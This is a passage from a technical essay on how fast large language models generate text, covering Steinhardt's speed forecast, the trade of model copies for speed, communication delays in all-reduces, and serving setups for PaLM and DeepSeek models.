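| Speaking | 160 | 3.6 | 13× | 29× |
| Reading non-fiction | 238 | 5.3 | 8.5× | 19× |
| Steinhardt's figure | 380 | 8.4 | 5.3× | 12× |
| AI 2027 | n/a | 13 | 3.5× | 7.9× |
| Thought written out in full | 4,200 | 93 | 0.5× | 1.1× |

Steinhardt acknowledged that a model's words differ from the words in a person's head. A model's words are finished writing, and some of it, such as code or an argument with references, would take a person much longer to produce than to think. But models are wordy, some much more than others, so each word may convey less. The conversion from words to tokens is also uncertain, and Steinhardt suspected that the true ratio of tokens to words was closer to 3:2 or 2:1 than to 4:3. At two tokens per word, 380 words per minute is 12.7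 tokens per second, which nearly matches the AI 2027 figure.

"Five times human speed" is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a model would finish a person's work. The forecast is easier to check in tokens per second.

### How an operator could trade copies for speed

The increase from five to 125 times human speed is based on Steinhardt's 2022 argument about matrix multiplication. The argument extends tensor parallelism by splitting each matrix along both its rows and its columns.

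Suppose a model multiplies the data for a batch of b tokens by a matrix with d rows and d columns. Engineers cut the matrix into square blocks with m rows and m columns and give each block to a different GPU, which takes (d/m)² GPUs. With 16-bit numbers, or two bytes each, every GPU has three jobs:

- It receives m numbers for each token and sends m numbers on, which comes to 4mb bytes over the network.
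- It reads its block from memory, along with the incoming data, and writes the results. That comes to 2m² + 4mb bytes.
- It performs 2m²b operations, two for each weight and token.

If these jobs overlap, the slowest one determines the time.

Halving both m and b cuts the number of operations to an eighth, because m appears twice in that product and b once. It cuts the amount of data only to a quarter, because each term contains just two of these factors. If arithmetic and data movement took equally long before, data movement now takes twice as long as arithmetic. The multiplication finishes in a quarter of the original time, and the arithmetic units are busy for half of that quarter.

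The same reasoning works for any factor k. Dividing m and b by k makes each multiplication k² times as fast and reduces utilization, the share of the chip's arithmetic capacity in use, to 1/k. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns on A100s, with 312 trillion operations and 2 TB of memory reads per second, the formulas give these values if the network is fast enough:

| k | Block side and batch size | GPUs | Memory time | Arithmetic time | Utilization |
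|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 256 | 0.79 µs | 0.86 µs | 100% |
| 2 | 256 | 1,024 | 0.20 µs | 0.11 µs | 55% |
| 4 | 128 | 4,096 | 0.05 µs | 0.01 µs | 27% |

At k = 1, 256 GPUs serve 512 users, or half a GPU per user. At k = 2, 1,024 GPUs serve 256 users, or four GPUs per user. Each user then gets tokens about four times as fast but uses eight times as many GPUs. In general, an operator can trade k³ copies of a model for one copy that runs k² times as fast. A "copy" here means one stream of output, so a batch of 512 counts as 512 copies even though they share one set of weights.

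With k = 5, the operator replaces 125 copies with one that is 25 times as fast. If the original copies ran at five times human speed, the new one runs at 125 times human speed. (That both numbers are 125 is a coincidence.) The chips' total output falls to a fifth of what it was.

Under Steinhardt's rule, a given speedup raises the cost per token less than cutting the batch alone would. In the earlier example of Llama 3 70B on eight H100s, cutting the batch made each user's output 5.1 times as fast but raised the cost per token 6.2-fold. Under the rule, the same speedup would raise the cost only 2.3-fold, because the operator also spreads the weights over more chips, so each chip has less to read.

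The argument also gives a minimum time for chips at full utilization. If C is the number of operations a GPU performs per second and M is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second, the smallest blocks and batches that keep the arithmetic units busy have m = b = 3C/M. One multiplication then takes:

2m²b ÷ C = 54C² ÷ M³

For an A100, this is about 0.7 microseconds. If the network between machines is the bottleneck, Steinhardt's estimate rises to 1.2 microseconds. Real systems achieve perhaps 30% to 50% of full utilization, and each step also adds a delay of about 1.5 microseconds, even when there is little data to move. Steinhardt therefore expected 4 to 5 microseconds per multiplication in practice. Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, needs 160 multiplications in a row, so a forward pass would take about 0.7 milliseconds. That is about 1,400 tokens per second, or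 170 times human speed.

Steinhardt calculated that such a system would need between 512 and 2,048 A100s for models with matrices 8,192 to 16,384 numbers wide. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, the figure was 576 GPUs in 72 machines. In theory, the model would run 72 times as fast as on one machine, but Steinhardt guessed that overhead would reduce this to 30 times. Few operators did anything like this in 2023, because it does not help with training and slightly reduces throughput. Steinhardt expected them to start once generation speed became a bottleneck.

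The k² rule covers only the time chips spend on arithmetic and moving data, and leaves out the fixed delay, which doesn't shrink with the blocks. Suppose an A100 system takes 4.5 microseconds per multiplication, 1.5 of them fixed delay. With k = 5, the other 3 microseconds shrink to 0.12, so the multiplication takes about 1.6 microseconds in total and the model runs 2.8 times as fast, instead of the 25 times given by the k² rule.

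Steinhardt noted in 2022 that delays would eventually become the bottleneck, but the 2023 forecast still described the rule as valid for speed gains of at least 100-fold. Later measurements suggest that the limit is much lower. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) reports that standard software on an A100 took at least about 4.5 microseconds to complete a matrix multiplication, however small. That is as long as Steinhardt's whole estimate, so smaller blocks would have gained nothing without better software. Network delays also grow as more GPUs take part, and *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) identifies this growth as the main reason operators cannot keep quadrupling speed by halving utilization. Even on recent systems, according to *SiFAR* (2026), a 397-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs would run 21% faster if its chips could skip the all-reduce.

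These delays limit a model's top speed, but a slow model can still be sped up considerably before it reaches that limit. At 42 tokens per second, a forward pass takes 24 milliseconds. At 1,050 tokens per second, which is 125 times human speed, it takes 0.95 milliseconds. A model with 160 successive multiplications of 4.5 microseconds each would need 0.72 milliseconds, so it could just reach that speed. A model with 240 would need 1.08 milliseconds, which is slightly too long. An operator could reach such speeds from a conventional setup, but could not apply the k² rule again to a model that already runs near them.

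### The forecast compared with late 2026

Steinhardt's median forecast was five times human speed, with a 50% chance that the true value would fall between 0.5 and 20 times human speed. This range assumes that operators run their chips for maximum throughput, and Steinhardt thought it was probably too narrow.

| Forecast | Multiple of human speed | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 0.5 | 4 |
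| Median | 5 | 42 |
| 75th percentile | 20 | 170 |
| Median with k = 5 | 125 | 1,050 |

Steinhardt's median forecast of five times human speed was largely a judgment. After more than ten hours with data on model sizes and chips, he was still very uncertain whether larger models would slow inference more than better hardware and software would speed it up. Further gains seemed to lose their practical value at roughly five times human speed.

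Larger models could have been slower because they take more work per token, particularly if they have more layers. Engineers can spread a wider layer over more chips, but the layers still have to run one after another. Steinhardt also worried about the chips' arithmetic speed, which was rising faster than their memory bandwidth. Keeping the chips fully used therefore required larger blocks and larger batches, which leaves less room for dividing the work.

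To track this, the forecast compares GPUs by M³/C², which is proportional to the speed of a model cut into the smallest efficient blocks. The value falls from 87 million for the 80 GB version of the A100 to 7.2 million for the H100. Most of this twelvefold drop comes from using the H100's arithmetic rate for 8-bit numbers but the A100's for 16-bit numbers. With 16-bit rates for both, the value falls only about threefold. It has since risen. By Nvidia's figures, memory bandwidth rose almost sixfold from the H100 to Rubin, and the 8-bit arithmetic rate almost ninefold. Because the formula cubes bandwidth but only squares arithmetic, the limit on speed is about 2.4 times as high.

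But Steinhardt also expected speed gains from better hardware, parallelism across GPUs, and methods such as early exiting, in which a model skips its remaining layers when a token is easy to predict. Companies also had a commercial reason to make models faster than people can read. Steinhardt did not list mixture of experts, which has also made large models faster.

Leading commercial models reached the forecast's median speed about four years early. At standard prices in November 2026, GPT-6 Astra ran at 5.3 times Steinhardt's human speed and Claude Fable 5.2 at 12 times. Neither reached the 75th percentile of 170 tokens per second, but their faster tiers would run at about 360 and 260 tokens per second, respectively, if they deliver the advertised gains. The forecast could still prove too high if much larger models arrive by 2030. But the expectation that extra speed would soon lose its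 value looks wrong, because much of what a model now writes is reasoning or code that nobody reads as it appears, and customers pay several times the standard price to get it sooner.

No flagship has reached 1,050 tokens per second, though the smaller GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark has.

Under the k² rule, the cost per token rises with the square root of the speed. An eightfold gain in speed should therefore cost 2.8 times as much, and OpenAI charges three times the standard price for its Ultrafast tier, rising to six. A 2.5-fold gain should cost 1.6 times as much, and Anthropic charges double for its fast mode. The rule gets the order of magnitude right, although prices are an imperfect guide to cost.

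### How many copies the training compute could run

Steinhardt also estimated that the computation used to train a leading model in 2030 would be enough for the model to do 1.8 million years of work at human speed, with a range of 400,000 to 10 million years. An organization that trains a model can use the same chips to run it afterwards.

The forecast starts from GPT-3, which took 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train and uses 3.5 × 10¹¹ per forward pass. The computation used for training could therefore run about 900 billion forward passes, each producing one token. A person thinking at 500 tokens per minute would need about 3,400 years to get through that many.

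Steinhardt then projected this ratio to 2030:

1. Two forecasts of training compute, 4.7 × 10²⁸ and 2.3 × 10²⁷ operations, have a geometric mean of about 10²⁸. This is roughly 33,000 times as much as GPT-3 used.
2. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, the best model size grows with the square root of compute. A budget 33,000 times as large therefore pays for about 180 times as many forward passes, each through a model 180 times as large. That gives about 620,000 years.
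3. GPT-3 was about four times too large for its budget by the same rule. A model of the right size would be cheaper to run, which raises the estimate to 2.5 million years.
4. Developers may run short of text. If high-quality text were a strict limit, the factor of 180 would fall to 8. If developers generated new text with models, it could rise to 300. Steinhardt settled on about 100.

Multiplying 3,400 by 4 and by 100 gives 1.4 million years, not 1.8 million, but the difference is small compared with the range.

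If training lasted no more than 1.2 years, the same chips could run at least 1.5 million copies at human speed. Steinhardt also described two ways to use the whole budget of 1.8 million years. At five times human speed, 1.8 million copies could each do a year's work in 2.4 months. At 125 times human speed, 360,000 copies could each do a year's work in three days.

The example with 360,000 copies gives the right amount of work but needs far more hardware than the 1.8 million slower copies. By Steinhardt's rule, one copy at 125 times human speed replaces 125 copies at five times human speed, so chips that can run 1.8 million of the slower copies could run only 14,400 of the faster ones. Each faster copy would still finish a year's work in three days, but together they would need 2.4 months to complete 360,000 years of work. High speed is useful for a few urgent tasks whose steps must be done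 in order. For work that can be divided among many copies, the slower copies get five times as much done on the same chips.

Newer estimates of training compute are higher. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that the largest systems of 2028, if companies build them for about $140 billion each, could train models with about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. That is five times what Steinhardt assumed for 2030 and would more than double the years of work under the square-root rule. Mixture-of-experts models would raise that number further because each token uses only a fraction of the weights.

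Chips are less busy when they generate text (decode) than when they train, especially when the texts are long. Accounting for this would lower the estimate, which counts operations and so assumes that chips are equally busy in both. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* puts the world's capacity at the end of 2025 between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second for one large open model, depending on the length of the requests. At 8.4 tokens per second, that corresponds to between 60 million and 2.4 billion copies at human speed.

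## Why adding chips stops helping: Epoch AI's model of communication delay

Steinhardt's rule fails at high speeds because communication delays grow with the number of chips. Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, mathematically modeled where the gains stop. Each added chip shortens the time spent reading weights but lengthens the time spent communicating. Llama 3 70B with 16-bit weights runs fastest on about 26 H100s, at 234 tokens per second, and slows down if more are added.

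An earlier essay by Erdil, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, attributed the limit to the time each matrix multiplication takes. A multiplication that keeps an A100's arithmetic units busy takes at least about 100 microseconds, and a large model needs about 200 in sequence for each token. That comes to 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second. But an operator can go much faster by leaving the arithmetic units partly idle, and communication then becomes the main obstacle.

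### Inside an all-reduce

In the simple version of Erdil's model, the chips carry out an all-reduce by passing their partial results around a ring. Suppose the ring has four GPUs, and each holds a partial result of 8,192 numbers, the width of Llama 3 70B. Each GPU divides its numbers into quarters.

1. Every GPU sends one quarter to the next GPU in the ring, which adds its own numbers for that quarter. Each GPU starts with a different quarter, so all the links are busy.
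2. The GPUs pass these running sums on twice more. After three steps, each GPU holds the finished total for one quarter. Engineers call this half of the process a reduce-scatter.
3. The GPUs then pass the finished quarters around the ring. After three more steps, each has all four. This half is an all-gather.

That makes six steps, or hops. A ring of R GPUs needs 2(R − 1) hops. Erdil assumes each hop takes about 1 microsecond, based on information from Nvidia. Very little of that microsecond is spent transmitting data. The whole partial result for one user's token is 16 kilobytes, which an H100 could receive from its neighbours in 0.04 microseconds.

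Most of the delay comes from coordination. A GPU must not read another GPU's result before the other has finished writing it, or overwrite a result that others are still reading. Software usually ensures this with barriers, points at which every GPU waits for all the others. *flash-comm* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2026) reports that a barrier alone took 4.33 microseconds on the B300, a recent Nvidia GPU, longer than the 3.33 microseconds that a complete all-reduce of one kilobyte took with optimized software.

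A switch connects each GPU in a server to all the others, so they do not have to form a ring. Serving software uses these direct connections for one-shot and two-shot all-reduces. In a one-shot all-reduce, every GPU reads the partial results of all the others and adds them up itself. In a two-shot all-reduce, each GPU adds up only its share of the numbers and then sends the total to the rest, which moves less data but needs a second round. *SiFAR* reports timings for both on H200s with 8 kilobytes of data. The one-shot version took 4.66 microseconds with four GPUs, half of it for barriers. The two-shot version took 5.11 microseconds with eight GPUs, including 3.15 for barriers.

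### Hundreds of exchanges per token

A few microseconds matter because the delay recurs throughout the forward pass. Each layer has an attention step and then a feedforward block. With a small number of chips, engineers can split the matrices so that each of these two parts needs only one all-reduce. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so NVIDIA's *Low Latency Inference Chapter 2* counts 252 all-reduces per forward pass.

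In that layout, every chip takes part in every all-reduce, so all-reduces become slow when there are many chips. Engineers can instead cut each matrix along both its rows and its columns, as in Steinhardt's argument. The chips then form a grid, and each all-reduce involves only one row or column of the grid. With 64 chips in an eight-by-eight grid, each all-reduce involves eight chips instead of 64. In general, with N chips, it involves √N chips and takes 2(√N − 1) hops.

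The drawback is that there are now four all-reduces per layer, one after each multiplication that has to wait for the one before:

- the multiplication that produces the queries, keys and values for attention
- the one that processes the output of attention
- the first multiplication of the feedforward block
- the second multiplication of the feedforward block

Over the 80 layers of Llama 3 70B, each token has to wait for 320 all-reduces.

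Measurements confirm that communication delay takes up a substantial share of decode time, though the share varies. In *SiFAR*'s tests, Llama 3.1 8B took 2.73 milliseconds per token on one H200 and 1.43 on eight, so eight times the memory bandwidth made it only 1.9 times as fast. All-reduces took 30% of the 1.43 milliseconds. *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (Mirzaei and Mitra, 2026) found that communication can take 30% to 40% of decode time. Wang and colleagues found only 11%, but their example was a slower system that took 14.7 milliseconds per step, so the same delay would be a smaller share.

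### The best number of chips

Erdil's simple formula adds the communication time to the time needed to read the weights:

time per token = layers × reductions per layer × hop delay × 2(√N − 1) + weight bytes ÷ (N × bandwidth)

The model leaves out attention over long texts and assumes unlimited network bandwidth, so communication time depends only on delay. It also assumes that the batch is small enough for reading from memory to take at least as long as arithmetic.

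At 16 bits, the weights of Llama 3 70B occupy 141 GB. Erdil puts the H100's bandwidth at 3.3 TB per second, so a single chip would need 42.7 milliseconds to read them. The 320 all-reduces, at 1 microsecond per hop, add 0.64 milliseconds × (√N − 1). The formula then gives:

| H100s | Communication | Reading weights | Total per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 ms | 10.7 ms | 11.3 ms | 88 |
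| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.3 ms | 6.5 ms | 154 |
| 16 | 1.9 ms | 2.7 ms | 4.6 ms | 218 |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 4.3 ms | 234 |
| 64 | 4.5 ms | 0.7 ms | 5.1 ms | 194 |
| 256 | 9.6 ms | 0.2 ms | 9.8 ms | 102 |

With 256 chips the model is slower than with eight, even though the chips spend almost no time reading.

The best number of chips is the one at which another chip would save as much reading time as it adds in communication. The saving is about weight bytes ÷ (N² × bandwidth), and the added delay is about layers × reductions × hop delay ÷ √N. Setting them equal gives:

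N^(3/2) = weight bytes ÷ (bandwidth × layers × reductions × hop delay)

For Llama 3 70B, the right-hand side is 42.7 ÷ 0.32, or about 133, so N is about 26. Putting this back into the first formula gives the shortest possible time:

minimum time = 3 × (layers × reductions × hop delay)^(2/3) × (weight bytes ÷ bandwidth)^(1/3) − 2 × layers × reductions × hop delay

For Llama 3 70B this is 4.91 − 0.64, or 4.27 milliseconds.

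An operator would rarely want to use all 26 chips needed for top speed, because 16 chips give 93% of that speed and the other ten add only 16 tokens per second.

### What makes a large model faster

For large models, the term subtracted at the end is small, so the minimum time is roughly proportional to the cube root of the reading time times the two-thirds power of the hop delay. Doubling memory bandwidth cuts the minimum time by only about 21%, while halving the hop delay cuts it by about 37%. For Llama 3 70B, the exact formula gives 307 tokens per second with twice the bandwidth and 361 with half the delay.

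Memory bandwidth helps much less here than in the single-chip calculation, where doubling it doubled the speed. Faster memory directly shortens only the time spent reading from memory. Part of the gain comes from needing fewer chips, which also shortens communication time.

Erdil checks the cube-root rule against the speeds of Groq, which designs chips for fast inference. Groq's chips read data from on-chip memory at up to 80 TB per second, 24 times the H100's rate, so the rule predicts a speedup of about 2.9 times, the cube root of 24. In 2024, Groq generally served models two to three times as fast as the fastest provider using Nvidia GPUs. This supports the rule only loosely, because Groq's chips and network differ from Nvidia's in many other ways.

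The minimum time depends on a model's shape as well as its size. Doubling the number of layers doubles the minimum time, because it doubles both the number of exchanges and the amount to read. Doubling the number of parameters by making each layer wider raises the minimum time by only 26%.

Developers usually do some of each. In the dense models that DeepMind trained for its Chinchilla study, the number of layers grew roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters. At that rate, the minimum time per token grows with the square root of model size, so it doubles for a dense model four times as large. The fastest speed for Llama 3 8B on Nvidia hardware in Artificial Analysis' 2024 data was 400 tokens per second. From that starting point, the rule predicts 135 tokens per second for a 70-billion-parameter model and 56 for a 405-billion-parameter model. The fastest provider served Llama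 3 70B at about 150.

The square-root rule holds only if the larger model also gets more chips. NVIDIA's *Low Latency Inference Chapter 1* reports 184 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 70B and 56 for Llama 3.1 405B, both on eight H200s with 8-bit weights and one user. Under the rule, the larger model should have reached about 76. With only eight chips, it spends a larger share of its time reading weights, and that time grows in direct proportion to model size.

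### PaLM on 64 chips

Google's 2022 measurements of PaLM are a better test, because Pope and colleagues searched for the best arrangement at each of three model sizes. Erdil takes the lowest times from their chart:

| PaLM parameters | Lowest time per token | Square-root rule, from the smallest model | If time were proportional to size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 ms | 4 ms | 4 ms |
| 62 billion | 13 ms | 11 ms | 31 ms |
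| 540 billion | 32 ms | 33 ms | 270 ms |

The largest model has 68 times as many parameters as the smallest and takes eight times as long. Pope and colleagues had already noticed the square-root relationship in their data, so Erdil's derivation explains a known pattern. Three points from one family of models are too few to determine the exponent precisely. Time grows somewhat faster than the square root of the parameter count between the two smaller models and more slowly between the two larger ones.

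The largest model ran on 64 of Google's TPU v4 chips, linked in a three-dimensional grid whose opposite edges connect. Pope and colleagues cut each feedforward matrix in both directions. For example, they would split the rows of a 1,024-by-4,096 matrix into four groups and the columns into 16, so that each chip holds a 256-by-256 block. Each chip keeps its block, and the tokens' data move between chips. Before a multiplication, the chips along one direction of the grid gather the data they need, and afterwards the chips along another direction add up the partial results. The next multiplication swaps the directions, and no chip needs a complete copy of the data. Pope and colleagues calculated that, with more than 16 chips, this layout moves less data than cutting the matrices in only one direction.

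Attention needed a different layout because PaLM's attention units all share one set of keys and values. Dividing the units among the chips would have forced every chip to store and read the whole KV cache, so Pope and colleagues divided the cache by user. With a batch of 64, each chip can hold one user's cache. This requires an extra exchange of data, but the data for one new token are tiny compared with a cache of 2,000 tokens.

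Their timings also show how little of each step goes to reading weights. With 8-bit weights and a batch of 64, a step took 28.5 milliseconds, although the chips could read the 540 GB of weights in 7 milliseconds. With 16-bit weights, which take another 7 milliseconds to read, the step took 36.9 milliseconds. The 8.4-millisecond increase is close to the extra reading time, which suggests that about 20 milliseconds went to communication and other work that does not depend on how many bytes the weights occupy. The 29% increase is near the 26% that the cube-root rule predicts for doubling the bytes.

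In Pope and colleagues' formula, communication time falls in proportion to 1/√N as chips are added, whereas in the simple version of Erdil's model it rises with √N. The results differ because the formula includes the volume of data but not the delay per hop, while Erdil's simple model includes the delay but not the volume. Volume matters more with large batches. Erdil estimates that it outweighs delay only when the chips exchange more than about 10 megabytes at a time. For a model 10,000 numbers wide, that takes a batch of about 500 per GPU, far more than anyone would use for fast generation.

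### Fewer exchanges through parallel attention

PaLM also needs fewer exchanges per layer than most models. In a standard transformer, the feedforward block works on the output of attention and has to wait for it. PaLM has parallel attention, in which both parts start from the same input and the chips add their outputs at the end:

standard: output = input + feedforward(attention(input))

parallel: output = input + feedforward(input) + attention(input)

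The chips can then do the first multiplication of both parts together, and do the same for the last, which cuts the number of successive all-reduces from four to two. In Erdil's formula, this has the same effect as halving the hop delay. A version of Llama 3 70B with this design could reach 361 tokens per second on about 41 H100s, instead of 234 on 26.

Pope and colleagues measured a smaller benefit. Each step took 14% longer when they gave PaLM 540B the standard design instead of parallel attention. But they used a batch of 512, where a step takes about 94 milliseconds and arithmetic takes up a much larger share of that time, so the gain should be larger for a single user. The developer has to train the model with parallel attention, so an operator can't add it to a finished model.

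### Costs, long texts and mixture of experts

Erdil's full model replaces the 1-microsecond hop with delays taken from the source code of NCCL, Nvidia's standard communication library. An all-reduce has a base delay of 6.8 microseconds. Each additional GPU within a server adds 1.2 microseconds, and each doubling of the number of servers adds 10 microseconds. Starting the program for each matrix multiplication takes about another 4 microseconds. Llama 3 70B needs 320 all-reduces and 320 matrix multiplications per token, so the base delays and program starts alone take 3.5 milliseconds. Under these assumptions, it could not exceed about 290 tokens per second, however many chips it had.

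The full model also accounts for the limit on how much data the network can carry. In the simple version, a large batch does not slow communication, so running at top speed costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest possible setup. In reality, the amount of data exchanged grows with the batch. For a model 10,000 numbers wide and a batch of 100 per GPU, sending this data can add 16 microseconds to each all-reduce. An operator who wants high speed therefore has to shrink the batch, which makes each token much more expensive.

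For long texts, Epoch AI's full model includes reading the KV cache. Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, stores about 360 kilobytes of cache per token, so with 100,000 tokens of text it has to read 36 GB for every new token. If an H100 costs $2 per hour, this reading alone costs about $6 per million output tokens, and a larger batch does not reduce it.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, stores a compressed cache of about 60 kilobytes per token, so the chips read about a sixth as much data. The compression adds arithmetic to attention, and Erdil finds that this arithmetic can become the bottleneck with texts as short as 10,000 tokens.

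For each model, Erdil searched over batch sizes, numbers of GPUs and ways of dividing the work to find the lowest cost at every speed. The result is a curve, and an operator has to choose a point on it. To find a plausible choice, Erdil assumed that customers value speed very highly, so that a token delivered twice as fast is worth 16 times as much. A somewhat weaker preference, with a factor of about eight, fitted the speeds that providers offered in 2024. These are the results for H100s at $2 per hour, with 8-bit weights, short texts and speculative decoding:

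| Model | Top speed (tokens/s) | GPUs at top speed | Chosen speed (tokens/s) | GPUs at chosen speed | Batch size | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 189 | 24 | 107 | 7 | 136 | $0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 122 | 48 | 61 | 8 | 58 | $1.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 215 | 14 | 116 | 54 | 247 | $1.10 |

DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters than either Llama model but a higher top speed, because each token uses only a few of its experts. It is also the only one of the three that needs fewer GPUs for its top speed than for the cheaper setup. With a single user, each token requires reading so few parameters that using more than 14 GPUs would add more delay than it saves. The cheaper setup serves 247 users, who together use nearly all the experts, so there is much more reading to divide among the GPUs.

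The top speed of 215 tokens per second requires fourteen GPUs, which together cost $28 per hour and serve one user. They produce 774,000 tokens per hour, so a million tokens cost about $36. That is 33 times the cost per token of the slower setup, for 1.9 times the speed.

### What later systems changed

Some real systems are faster than the full model's maximum. In the model, Llama 3 70B can generate at most 152 tokens per second on H100s without speculative decoding, and this takes 24 chips. NVIDIA reached 184 tokens per second with only eight H200s. The H200 has about 43% more memory bandwidth, but by the cube-root rule this would raise the maximum only to about 171. The delays in real systems must therefore be shorter than Erdil assumed.

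One reason is better communication software. The formula in NCCL's source code gives 15.2 microseconds for an all-reduce among eight GPUs in one server. On H200s, *SiFAR*'s baseline took 5.11 microseconds, a recent version of NCCL was slightly faster, and *SiFAR*'s method took 2.44.

The delay also grows less with the number of chips than Erdil expected. In a ring, going from two GPUs to eight raises the number of hops from two to 14. In *SiFAR*'s tests, the time for the best existing method rose from 3.36 to 5.11 microseconds, and for the new one only from 2.36 to 2.44. If the delay stayed constant, adding chips would never slow the model down, although each one would still help less than the one before. However, the tests used at most eight GPUs, well below Erdil's optimum for a large dense model.

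In the full model, data must travel between servers over a slower network when there are more than eight GPUs. An all-reduce across 64 GPUs in eight servers takes about 24 microseconds in this model. By the same formula, it would take about 15 if all 64 shared one fast network. Nvidia now sells such systems, and says the number of GPUs on one fast network grew from eight to 32 with the GH200 NVL32, and to 72 with the GB200 NVL72. In Nvidia's test of the 32-GPU system, which measured only prefill, the system processed a 122,880-token prompt for Llama 3.1 405B three times as fast as eight H200s did.

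Erdil also assumes that chips cannot read weights while they communicate. But the weights a chip needs next do not depend on the result of the all-reduce, so it can copy them from HBM into the faster memory on the processor while it waits. Erdil mentions this but leaves it out for simplicity. An H100 has about 50 megabytes of suitable memory, so 35 H100s could together hold a whole layer of a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. If reading overlapped completely with communication, the simple formula would give about 320 tokens per second on 35 H100s, instead of 229.

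*PRESERVE* (Yüzügüler, Zhuang and Cavigelli, 2025) describes such a system, built at Huawei. The software automatically inserts instructions to load weights and parts of the KV cache during each all-reduce, and it limits how much it loads so that the data all fit in the small memory. On a commercial AI chip, it made open models run up to 1.6 times as fast.

Overlapping can at most double the speed, and only when reading and communication take equally long. It helps less with a mixture of experts because, as *SiFAR* notes, a token's experts are not determined until the all-reduce has finished. The 30% that all-reduces took for Llama 3.1 8B was measured on a system that already loaded weights in advance. In *We Bought the Whole GPU*, Spector, Juravsky and colleagues (2025) overlapped arithmetic, reading and communication in a single program for Llama 70B on H100s. Throughput on 65,536 prompts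 was more than 22% higher than with a standard serving system, but this does not show how much a single user would gain.

NVIDIA's *Blackwell Breaks the 1,000 TPS/User Barrier With Meta’s Llama 4 Maverick* describes a system that combines several of these improvements. Engineers merged each all-reduce with the operations that follow it, let each program start loading data before the previous one finished, and added speculative decoding. The system ran Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, at more than 1,000 tokens per second for one user on eight B200 GPUs, four times the previous best on the same generation of chips.

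Faster all-reduces would not be enough on their own. At 184 tokens per second, Llama 3.1 70B takes 5.4 milliseconds per token on eight H200s. Reading the weights takes at least 1.8 milliseconds, and 160 all-reduces at 5.11 microseconds each would take 0.8 milliseconds. That leaves about half the time for starting programs, reading memory at less than full speed and other delays within each GPU.

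## DeepSeek's models: from clusters of eight-GPU servers to a 72-GPU rack

In the dense models above, chips exchange little data per token, and most of the communication time is fixed delay. Expert parallelism in a mixture-of-experts model moves far more data when many people use the system, so the speed of the links matters too. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, has described its use of expert parallelism in unusual detail. In February 2025, its users each received 20 to 22 tokens per second from eight-GPU servers on an ordinary network. In 2026, a rack that joins 72 newer GPUs with much faster links ran a larger DeepSeek model at about 100 tokens per second for each of many simultaneous users.

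### The serving system of early 2025

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. R1, the company's reasoning model, has the same design. Each expert layer contains 256 routed experts and one shared expert. Every token goes through the shared expert and eight of the routed ones.

The company ran both models on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between GPUs. At 8 bits the weights fill 671 GB, slightly more than one eight-GPU server can hold, but DeepSeek spread them over many more GPUs. According to *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), it ran prefill on groups of 32 GPUs, each holding nine routed experts per layer, and decode on groups of 144 GPUs, each holding two. A GPU with two experts per layer has few weights to read, and those experts still receive tokens from the users of all 144 GPUs. Each GPU handled attention only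 for its own users and kept their KV caches, so the caches stayed in place during decode.

DeepSeek ran prefill and decode on separate machines because, if one GPU does both, users in the middle of an answer have to wait while it processes someone else's long prompt. Separate machines also let the operator choose a different batch size and number of GPUs for each stage, but the KV cache then has to move from the prefill machine to the decode machine. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the company's engineers, gives the cache size as 70 kilobytes per token. For a text of 5,000 tokens that is about 350 megabytes, which one GPU's network link can send in about 9 milliseconds.

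Some experts receive more tokens than others, and a layer is not finished until the busiest GPU finishes. DeepSeek published the software it uses to even out the load. In the decode groups, it added 32 duplicates to the 256 routed experts, for a total of 288, or two for each of the 144 GPUs. If one expert receives twice as many tokens as the average, two GPUs can each hold a copy and process half of its tokens.

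DeepSeek also overlapped communication with computation by splitting each batch into two halves, called micro-batches. While the GPU computes attention or experts for one half, the other half's data travels over the network, and then they swap. This raises throughput by keeping the GPU busy, but it doesn't make an individual token arrive sooner, because each half has to wait while the GPU works on the other.

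### Throughput per server and speed per user

In the 24 hours to noon on February 28, 2025, Beijing time, the service received 608 billion tokens and generated 168 billion. It used 227 servers on average and 278 at peak, and at night DeepSeek moved some of them to research and training. More than half of the input, 342 billion tokens, matched text whose KV cache was already on disk, so the prefill machines processed only the other 266 billion.

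A prefill server handled 73,700 input tokens per second, including cached ones, and a decode server wrote 14,800 output tokens per second. The overview gives these figures for "each H800", which could mean a single GPU, but Atlas Cloud's blog post *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* gives them per eight-GPU server. The day's totals confirm the per-server figures, since at those rates the input would occupy 96 servers around the clock and the output 131, for a total of 227.

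A server generating 14,800 tokens per second can serve about 700 simultaneous users at 21 tokens per second each, or 88 users per GPU. A decode group of 144 GPUs would then serve about 12,700 people at once, and each copy of an expert would receive about 350 tokens per step, compared with about three per expert in the earlier example with 100 users and 64 experts. DeepSeek had enough traffic to fill very wide groups with one model, which few other operators could have done.

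The system was cheap and slow. At $2 per GPU-hour, the decode servers cost about $0.30 per million output tokens. Erdil's model assumes the same hourly price for H100s, but its setup for DeepSeek-V3 is faster and more expensive, running at 116 tokens per second and costing $1.10 per million.

### A token's path through an expert layer

Suppose that a user's KV cache is on GPU 5 of a decode group. In each layer, the user's newest token takes this path:

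1. GPU 5 computes attention for the token. The result is a list of about 7,000 numbers.
2. The routing network picks eight experts, which are mostly on other GPUs. GPU 5 sends the list to each of them, using one byte per number. Engineers call this exchange dispatch.
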